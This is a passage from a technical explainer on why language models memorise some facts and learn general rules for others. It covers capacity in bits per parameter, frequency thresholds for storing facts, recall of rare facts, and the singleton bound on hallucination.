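They tested this on rule 90, which switches a cell on when exactly one of its two upper neighbours is on. In one version of the training data, 13 to 15 of the 20 starting cells were on. When most cells are on, seeing one neighbour on suggests that the new cell will be off, because the other neighbour is probably on too. With this hint, networks trained on the larger datasets learned the rule in far fewer steps, as measured on ordinary random rows. Small random samples contain weaker hints of the same kind by accident, and these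 fade as the sample grows, which may be why more data slowed the learning of rule 90.

The same study demonstrates the tendency to learn rules. The researchers gave networks pairs of five-letter strings and trained them to produce a 6 × 6 table of alignment scores, followed by four random bits fixed for each pair. A rule determines the table, but the networks have to memorise the bits. With few examples, the networks learned both at about the same pace, but with many they learned the 36 scores before the four bits.

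Among rules of equal length, those that improve prediction even when partly learned are much easier for a network to find. A lot of knowledge about the world is probably like this, since a rough idea of geography or medicine already helps to predict text about them, but some mathematics and cryptography is not.

### Many tasks and few

Other experiments test the effect of the number of different questions rather than the number of examples. They focus on in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

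The simplest set-up uses urns filled with balls of eight colours. Before training, the researchers fix a number of urns, D, each with its own mix of colours. Every training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball. It can store the mix in every urn, work out from the draws so far which urn they came from, and predict from that urn's mix. Or it can store no mixes and count the colours drawn so far. If 4 of the first 10 balls from an unknown urn are red, the best estimate of the chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1) / (10 + 8), or 28%. Counting works on any urn, but on the training urns it is less accurate than using the stored mixes, because a few draws are often enough to recognise a familiar urn.

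This reverses the usual roles, because here the list is more accurate than the rule but also more complex. More training on the same urns should therefore favour the list. Adding urns should favour the rule, because it makes the list longer without changing the rule.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found both effects, with urns and in two other settings (fitting a linear formula and classifying items). Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. In between, networks often learned the general rule first and lost it with further training. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, M for memorising and G for generalising, with weights given by

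log [P(M) / P(G)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − log 2 × (K_M(D)^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better M predicts the training sequences. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard programs. If α were 0 and β were 1, the formula would be the break-even comparison, apart from the constant γ. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained networks. The formula then closely matched the networks' predictions, including under conditions not used for fitting. For the linear formulas, for example, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

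The theory's main weakness is that it relies on fitted numbers. Networks trade accuracy against length at a rate that depends on the network and the task, and the theory does not predict that rate. Wider networks, for instance, penalised length less and memorised more. The model also assumes that networks have only two strategies.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) removed the fitted numbers. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* uses the same urns in another guise: a document has one of D topics, and each topic has its own frequencies for a vocabulary of K words. To store the topics, a network has to estimate about D × K frequencies. With N documents of T words each, even the best possible learner still pays an average excess of

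D(K − 1) / (2NT)

per word, in natural units of information (one unit is about 1.44 bits). Added up over the whole training set, this excess grows as half the number of frequencies times the logarithm of N, which is the kind of accumulated loss that the previous section used as a model cost. The counting rule needs only about K² adjustable numbers, however many topics there are. It should therefore appear first if there are enough topics, and give way once the training set has more words than there are frequencies to estimate.

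Small transformers followed this prediction closely. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, the predicted change comes at about 128 documents, and doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed. At that scale, the loss on familiar topics fell towards its minimum while the loss on new topics rose. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general rule will be temporary as data grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. Wurgaft and colleagues had found that the time to the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, but they counted training steps, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen counted documents and searched for good training settings.

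Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found one such limit in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained networks on Markov chains, random processes that move between states, here ten, with each next state depending only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never acquired the full general rule. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it learned the rule but later replaced it with memorised chains. Above 7,000, the rule should last indefinitely, because the network cannot store and retrieve that many chains. They extrapolated the upper figure from how long the network took to replace the rule. This time grew with the number of chains, and the curve they fitted to it rises without limit near 7,000.

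The lower threshold depended on learning speed. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of only the general circuit, without changing the data or architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they included which chain each sequence came from in the network's input, which makes memorising faster, the threshold rose tenfold. The first result is clearer evidence for the effect of speed, because the second intervention also makes the memorising strategy simpler. With exactly 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into two groups. Some learned the rule early, and others had not learned it after 50,000 training steps. This suggests that chance can determine which solution a network adopts near the break-even point, because the solution that develops first takes over prediction before the other has developed.

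### From clean tasks to web text

Modular addition has one exact rule. Varma and colleagues think the sharp change in grokking depends on there being nothing useful between memorizing the answers and learning that rule. Predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and no single circuit predicts the next word perfectly. Marty and colleagues also note that real tasks contain many overlapping, partly reliable clues. If language models have break-even points between memorizing and using a rule, they probably have a great many, one for each regularity, and together these would look like steady improvement.

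Another difference is that a grokking run repeats the same few thousand examples, sometimes for millions of passes, whereas a language model often sees each document only once. Storing an answer that never recurs does not improve later predictions, so there is less reason to expect a language model to memorise its documents first and find the rules later. But an answer can recur even if no document does. A model that reads a thousand different pages with the same popular misconception can store the misconception without storing any of the pages. Cagnetta and Christensen make a related point when they object to the word "memorising" for what their networks did, because the networks had stored the topics, which they pieced together from many documents, and not the documents themselves.

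The experiments also differ in what it means to lose the general rule. The urns and topics that the networks stored were real, so a network that switched from counting to relying on them became more accurate about the world it was trained on and less able to deal with anything new. It lost generality, but nothing false replaced the rule. In the modular sums, too, every training answer was correct, so the rule and the memorized list agreed on all of them.

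Only Marty and colleagues tested a true rule against wrong answers, using flipped labels, and their network had a cue that predicted the errors perfectly. Most mistakes in web text come with weaker cues. A network can also keep a rule and store exceptions to it. Most of these experiments leave out this option because they compare one pure strategy with another, but it may be the usual case for a language model.

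## How often must a fact appear before a model of limited size stores it?

A network that stores a rule and exceptions to it needs room for both, and bits that record one fact can't record another. Its capacity is small compared with the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At the paper's estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the size of the text.

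### How many bits does a parameter hold?

Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on data whose exact information content they know. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, counting the choice of pronoun, so one person's details take 47.6 bits. They used the network's loss on the names and on the words that state these facts to calculate the minimum information it must have stored.

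Networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, largely regardless of their depth or width. This required each fact to appear 1,000 times during training, usually in different wording. When each fact appeared 100 times, the networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some fine-tuning, they could also answer direct questions about most of these facts, so they had learned more than how to complete familiar sentences. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

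Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No rule can predict random tokens, so a model can reduce their code length only by storing them. As the researchers added strings, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the strings.

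The gap between 2 and 3.6 seems to come largely from what each method counts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied both methods to the same networks, trained on biographies. For networks with 16-bit weights, the method of Morris and colleagues gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as the other. The paper attributes the excess to information about individual people beyond the attributes the other method scores, but does not settle which method better captures factual knowledge.

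Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained small one-layer transformers on random (subject, relation, object) facts, tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. As the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920, the width a network needed to memorise all of them grew only with the logarithm of that number.

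However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of trainable numbers for each entity and grew with the number of facts. The information in random facts grows at least in proportion to their number, so for large sets the table must hold most of it. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and can't add an entry for every person it reads about. The proportional estimates are therefore still a reasonable guide for such models, though better training might raise them. Basareh and colleagues also found that facts took less room when some followed from others, as when "A is married to B" implies "B is married to A".

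A model can't use all of its capacity for facts, because its weights also have to hold grammar, style and general skills. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than one would expect from the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge displaces them.

Evidence from released models suggests that better training does little to reduce the number of parameters a model needs to store arbitrary facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year in which someone founded a little-known museum. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models were not detectably better than older ones of the same size, even though small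 models had improved greatly at reasoning in that time.

### What should a model store first?

The Kolmogorov structure function describes the best possible use of a limited budget. For each permitted model size, it gives the shortest code length for the data that any model within that size can achieve. For a text X and a budget of C bits,

h(C) = min { −log₂ P_M(X) : K(M) ≤ C },

where K(M) is the length of the shortest program that describes the model M. No procedure can calculate this function in general, but Pan and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on the loss that real networks of each size can reach.

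Suppose a text contains many arbitrary facts that all take the same number of bits to store. If a fact appears m times, each bit of model used to store it saves m bits of code, so the best model stores the most frequent facts first. The curve therefore starts steep and flattens as the model grows and stores rarer facts. A compressor with unlimited room would store every fact that appears at least twice, but a smaller one may only have room for facts that appear hundreds of times.

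Pan and colleagues predict that models learn grammar before facts. In their theory, every sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a syntax for expressing it. The syntax has a fixed size, but the supply of knowledge keeps growing, and it includes a few items that recur constantly and many that are rare. They prove that an ideal learner's excess loss from syntax falls roughly as 1/N after N sentences, while their bound on the excess loss from knowledge falls more slowly. If the model has limited capacity, the best allocation gives essentially none of it to items below a certain frequency.

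They tested this on synthetic biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Early in training, the loss fell for everyone, which they interpret as the network learning the sentence patterns. It then fell fastest for the most frequent people and later for the rarer ones. Small networks learned only the most frequent group, and each increase in size allowed networks to learn less frequent people too. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data.

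When every person in the data appeared equally often, the loss hardly changed until the network reached a critical size, and then it dropped sharply. Storing any one person was as useful as storing any other, so networks did not gradually add rarer people as they grew.

### Biographies mixed with web text

Real training sets contain a small amount of fact-dense text and much more of other text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this mixture by combining synthetic biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The networks trained on it had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The recall test gave each network the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and required an exact answer. Random guessing would succeed 0.44% of the time.

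In one series of experiments, researchers trained networks with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. They varied the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that came from biographies.

| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The change was sharper for a network with 410 million parameters and a dataset of 1.28 million biographies. Recall stayed near zero up to a mixing ratio of 30%, then reached 80% at a ratio of 40%. When the ratio was fixed and the networks grew, recall also stayed close to zero up to a critical size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger at lower mixing ratios.

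To test whether the networks needed more training, Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run at a mixing ratio of 20% to 512 billion tokens, by which point each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall was still near zero, although Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had needed only 1,000 exposures to fill their capacity. The 410-million-parameter network also failed after about 200 exposures, but this is weaker evidence because 200 may be too few. As the researchers lowered the mixing ratio, the training time needed to reach a given level of recall eventually grew at least exponentially.

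The networks were also large enough to store all the biographies. The five facts about each person come to about 46 bits, so 320,000 people need about 15 million bits, plus a few million for the names. A network with 70 million parameters can store 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, but it used that room for web text instead.

A general skill, like a fact, has to appear often enough in the training data before a network will learn it. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced the documents containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points. When they mixed this collection with ordinary web text, networks again failed below a critical size or mixing ratio and improved rapidly above it. One network solved 60% of new problems after seeing less than 5% of all possible ones, so it had learned a procedure.

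### The marginal value of a bit

Gu and colleagues explain these jumps by comparing the network to someone packing a knapsack, who has limited space and does best by choosing the items with the most value for the room they take up. For the network, the value of a bit of capacity is the amount by which it lowers the average loss.

Suppose a fraction f of all predictions depends on a certain fact. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the loss on each of those predictions by one bit, so it lowers the average loss by f bits. Each further bit lowers the average loss by the same amount, until the network has stored the whole fact.

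Web text contains patterns of every degree of usefulness, and the best ones go in first. Gu and colleagues assume that the best achievable loss on web text follows a power law, as it roughly does in practice:

L(M) = L₀ + A × M^(−α),

where M is capacity, L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. The derivative gives the value of one more bit, which is α × A × M^(−(α+1)). This shrinks as M grows, because the most useful patterns are already in the model.

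The fact is worth storing only if f is larger than the value of using the same bit for web text. (Strictly, the web value should also be multiplied by web text's share of the training data, but this is close to 1 when the facts make up a small part.) The threshold frequency is therefore

f_threshold ∝ M^(−(α+1)).

The biographies all appeared equally often, so a bit of capacity used on any of them improved prediction by the same amount. As long as a bit used on web text improved prediction more, the best network stored no biographies. Once a bit used on web text helped less than one used on biographies, all additional capacity went to biographies until the network had stored them all. Longer training doesn't change this, because a biography that appears 3,000 times in a very long run still makes up the same share of the text.

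To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and made them 1% of the training text. For each model size, they went through the groups from most to least frequent and found the first one on which recall fell below 80%. The loss on FineWeb-Edu gave α ≈ 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, while the observed exponent was 1.152.

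Increasing capacity tenfold lowers the threshold by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19, with the predicted exponent, and by a factor of about 14 with the observed one. The table shows the effect of both exponents for a training text of fixed length, assuming that a fact must appear 1,000 times before the original network stores it.

| Capacity | Mentions needed (predicted exponent) | Mentions needed (observed exponent) |
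|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 times | 411 | 450 |
| 10 times | 52 | 70 |
| 100 times | 3 | 5 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that training is long enough for the model to store any fact worth storing, but a handful of exposures may be too few. Storing a fact that is ten times rarer requires about 6 times the capacity with the predicted exponent and 7.4 times with the observed one.

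Both exponents are above 1, so the threshold falls faster than capacity grows, as the theory implies. But the gap between the two predictions widens with capacity, reaching a factor of 1.8 after a hundredfold increase. Computing costs also kept Gu and colleagues from repeating most of their experiments with different random seeds.

The theory of Pan and colleagues leads to the same relationship through a different argument. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common fact falls as k^(−s), and a network stores a number of facts proportional to its capacity M. The rarest fact it stores has a frequency proportional to M^(−s), and the loss from the facts it leaves out falls as M^(−(s−1)). The exponent for this threshold frequency is again one more than the exponent for the loss. From the loss curves of their own networks on FineWeb-Edu, Pan and colleagues estimate that s is between 1.35 and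 1.5, so ten times the capacity would lower the threshold by a factor of 22 to 32.

Tests on released models are rougher because nobody knows exactly how often each fact appeared in their training text. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and estimated frequency from monthly views of the related Wikipedia pages. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, but the exponent differed between families.

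A single curve fitted to 30 models also sloped downward, but it fit the data too loosely for precise predictions. Gu and colleagues used it to estimate GPT-4's size at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Pan and colleagues saw a similar cutoff on PopQA in networks they trained themselves, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also relates recall to model size and topic frequency.

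### Learning a rare fact and losing it again

The marginal-value argument describes a network's best final state, but gradient descent still has to reach it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) examined what happens during training, beginning with small networks that learned a mixture of 32 simple tasks, some common and some rare. They prove that, in this setting, the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest value, which is the frequency of a task times how much the feature contributes to it. The knapsack argument gives the same ranking.

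In narrow networks, each batch of examples from a rare task changed the weights, but updates from the common tasks undid the change before the next batch arrived. Wider networks had enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely. Those tasks then produced only weak updates, so the changes from the rare task persisted and accumulated.

The researchers then trained OLMo language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two invented tasks, one about the order of arbitrary tokens and the other about modular addition, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare. In these models, the updates from ordinary text and those from the inserted task also interfered with each other much less.

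The models also learned the task less well when the examples arrived in large groups separated by long gaps than when the same number arrived at even intervals. A formula based only on frequency can't account for this. A fact that appears in a burst of news stories and then disappears may therefore need more mentions than one that appears steadily, although Huang and colleagues tested tasks, not individual facts.

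### Storing more by teaching less

If a model stores a fact only when it appears often enough, removing some facts can help the model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tried this with a 410-million-parameter network that had learned nothing when 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of its training text. They discarded some of the people at random and repeated the remaining biographies more often to keep the share at 20%. With 800,000 people left, each biography appeared 1.6 times as often as before, and recall was 1.22%. With 720,000 left, each appeared 1.78 times as often as before, and recall was 39.81%, or at least 1.4 million correct facts. The threshold evidently lay between those two frequencies.

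Learning the biographies took capacity away from web text. The loss on web pages was 2.667 without any biographies in training, 2.668 with the full set, of which the network stored almost nothing, and 2.687 with the 720,000 people it partly learned. This does not explain why the loss rose to 2.722 when the full set made up 30% of the text, since recall was still at chance.

The method also worked on the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies. When biographies made up 10% of the text, using only half of them quadrupled the number of facts the network learned.

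Stating a fact more briefly can also raise its frequency, because a shorter version can appear more often in the same number of tokens. The researchers added one-line summaries with each person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall share of biographical text the same. Summaries equal to 10% of the original biographies' length roughly doubled how often each fact appeared, and the network learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the network learned 20 times as many. The theory predicts this steep increase for facts near the threshold.

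Junk text in the training data can also reduce how much useful information a network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on a mixture in which seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the networks had stored only a twentieth as much about them as they would have without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, they had stored almost as much. When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 people, it did not reduce what the networks stored about the useful biographies.

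This recovery contrasts with the results of Gu and colleagues, where 3,000 exposures had no effect. The marginal-value argument may explain the difference. Storing a biography that never recurs doesn't improve later predictions, so such biographies slow learning but don't take up capacity permanently. Web text, by contrast, keeps supplying patterns that improve prediction more than a rare fact does. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold. The token worked like the name of a reliable website, and the network learned by itself which text to store.

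### Common errors and rare corrections

The threshold applies to false statements as well as true ones. Suppose the training text gives a popular false answer about an arbitrary fact 5,000 times and the correct answer 100 times. If the threshold is 1,000 mentions, the network stores the false answer and leaves out the correct one. Storing the correct answer would save bits only in the 100 places where it appears, however often the question comes up.

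With ten times the capacity, the threshold falls to between 52 and 70 mentions, and the network stores both answers. Unless the context shows which answer to expect, the network will still give the false one a probability of about 98%, because the text gives that answer about 98% of the time. So a network needs enough capacity to store a correction before it can get an arbitrary fact right, but that capacity doesn't guarantee a right answer.

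When a network already has a rule that gives the right answer, limited capacity can keep it from learning errors. Suppose it has learned long multiplication, and a few web pages give the same wrong product. If that error appears too rarely to reach the threshold, the network doesn't store it and answers with the rule. The rule must also improve predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses, as the slope experiment showed. It can do so even if no single product appears often enough to be stored, because it helps predict all of them.

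Morris and colleagues saw a related effect in networks trained on real text. Loss on new text began to improve only when the training set became too large for the network to memorise. They suggest that a network without room for every passage has to save space by sharing information between passages. That favours general patterns over individual entries, although a widespread misconception can also be such a pattern.

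Larger networks can store rarer statements, both true and false. A network with ten times the capacity has room for a correction that appeared 100 times, but also for a wrong multiplication result that appeared equally often. The smaller network would have given the right result instead.

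## What do models get right on topics that few documents cover?

A training set may contain millions of documents that rely on the physics of beams and only one that mentions a particular footbridge. A model that has learned the physics can predict that the bridge will sag more under a heavier load. It can't work out the year the bridge opened, and one mention is probably too few for the model to store the date. On topics that few documents cover, a model may get derivable facts right and arbitrary facts wrong, even when both appear in the same document.

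In the earlier break-even example, having already learned nine tenths of a theory from other topics cut the number of questions the theory had to answer from 1,715 to 172. Even a niche topic might supply that many. Learning from other topics doesn't help in this way with arbitrary facts. For example, two hundred opening dates take about as many bits to store whether or not the model has learned any physics.

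### Rules carry over to new cases

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million documents from the training data had influenced the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

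The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. The researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they almost never found it there, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope questions too, whatever the numbers, and many of the top documents showed how to do the calculation in formulas or code. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that as models in another family grew, their answers to factual questions followed the frequencies in the training text more closely, while their translations and reasoning became more novel.

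Neither study tested obscure topics directly. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer because it included invented names, an extreme case in which no training documents cover the subject. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, such as who is older than whom, and asked about a third that followed from them. The larger of the 11 models answered reliably on most of the 14 kinds of problem, including when the names were invented.

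However, a model can encode a fact without being able to use it to learn something new. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) trained models on arbitrary relations that depended on familiar ones. For example, every place in Europe might get the label "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". The models saw the labels for some places, with no mention of continents, and then had to label others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also choose it for Munich.

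How well this worked depended on how the model stored the original relation. For each of 70 relations, Mehri and Schütze tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the pretrained model's internal activity. Higher accuracy predicted more success on the new relation, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each of 11 models. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often their subjects appeared in training text, and how many examples and answers there were. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model may extend a theory to a niche topic only if it holds the theory in a usable form.

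Learning rules can also conflict with storing isolated facts. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which a rule determines most of the training labels and the rest are random. The random labels stand for facts, but the learner can't distinguish them from errors. A penalty on large weights can therefore help it apply the rule to new cases while making it forget the facts. With enough spare capacity, the learner can both learn the rule and memorize the facts, though how well depends on its design.

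### Coverage and recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

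People given the relevant background text did best on the rarest questions, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, which suggests that those documents had caused the higher accuracy. By extending the trend for BLOOM models, the researchers estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on rare questions.

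In a more recent study, *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues measured the effects of model size and coverage together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and evaluated the 8,913 references they received. References are a good test of how well models recall arbitrary facts, since nobody can derive a paper's authors, year and journal from its subject. An automated service scored each reference against scholarly databases, and a language model scored its relevance. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score between 0 and 1.

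For coverage, the researchers used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly literature. This ranged from 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas to 8.6 million for energy. They then fitted a formula to 16 models that use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

S is the number of works and P is the number of parameters. The printed coefficients fit the results only if P is in billions. The formula then gives 0.69 for a model with 405 billion parameters on a topic with about 38,000 works, which is the geometric mean for the 24 topics. The two models of that size averaged 0.64 and 0.70. If P were the full number of parameters, the formula would give almost exactly 1 on every topic.

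Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 1.48 to the sum inside the brackets. Adding the same amount through coverage takes 10^(1.48/0.46), or about 1,650, times as many works on a topic. By the same formula, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, while a model with 405 billion parameters reaches it on topics with about 780 works.

Small models often replaced the rare references they lacked with common ones. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter model were the same well-known book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Another small model named an author called Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models correctly recalled less-cited papers. The median paper recalled by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter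 version. *RPDR* (2026), which concerns questions about rare subjects, likewise describes models confusing rare facts with more popular ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention. Their formula gives about 33 trillion with the rounded coefficients they print, and rounding alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Both figures are far larger than the models used to fit the formula. The formula also predicts a score of 0.56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on rural dropout prevention, well above the actual score, perhaps because this model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

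The contrast between those two topics is also unusually large for this model. Across all 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with coverage (0.02), compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. The researchers attribute this to its high scores on nearly every topic. Each score is based on at most ten references, so a single low score is weak evidence.

The study is also observational, and the number of works in OpenAlex is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in training text. Size and coverage together explain 60% of the variation in quality. All the references were in English, and other kinds of facts may behave differently. Smith co-founded the company whose service checked the references. The other four authors compared the service's verdicts with human judgements. The two matched 94.4% of the time, and the service never marked an invented reference as real.

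A model can store a rare fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to that fact and asking it to supply the missing detail. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played at a given place).

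| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts on the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts on the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Letting the model reason before answering raised its recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rarer facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. This fits next-token training, which rewards a model for producing a fact in the contexts where it appears, because a rare fact appears in few contexts. The passages may have made some details easier to guess, and even little-read Wikipedia pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article, so the result is weak evidence about facts that appear in one obscure document.

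### The singleton argument

Kalai and co-authors estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They base this on a method for estimating how much the training text leaves out.

Suppose a training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Ana, three are about Ben, and Chloe, Dev and Ela have one each. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, so here it is 3/10, or 30%. (Three of the five people appear only once, but the 60% this gives is not the singleton rate.)

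This rate estimates how often the next statement will be about somebody new. We can see this by removing one of the ten statements at random and treating it as the next to arrive. If it is about Chloe, Dev or Ela, who have one statement each, the other nine don't mention that person. This happens three times in ten, so if future questions follow the same pattern as the training text, about 30% will be about people who don't appear in that text. Any date the model gives for them has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

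The unavoidable errors are therefore mostly about people who never appear in the text. A model may have stored Chloe's birthday correctly. If it lacks the capacity to store it, its error rate will be even higher.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate on arbitrary facts is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ.

E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training statements. The third term allows for chance and shrinks as N grows. With 1,000 statements it exceeds 1, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. With a million, it lowers the guaranteed error rate by 11.8 percentage points. With 100 million, it lowers it by about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 30% guarantees an error rate of at least 28%, minus δ.

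The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Ordinary next-token training should keep δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but it would then no longer match its training text. Later training can teach it to give such answers, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage them by giving them no credit.

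*Innovation* (2026) separates Kalai and Vempala's original claim that some errors are unavoidable from their claim that the rate of such errors is close to the share of facts missing from the training data. It notes that one version of the original bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts were repeated in training data to test how repetition affects false output. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why errors didn't rise one for one with the share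 of facts seen once. They found the same broad pattern when they fine-tuned larger networks on invented biographies.

They also found that repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% in one of the larger networks. This happened because the network became overconfident about the repeated facts and so produced them more often, not because it had learned the missing ones.

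Topics with few documents are likely to have high singleton rates, because fewer other documents could repeat any given fact. A hundred pages on the history of one village may each contain dates that appear nowhere else.

### When the few documents are wrong

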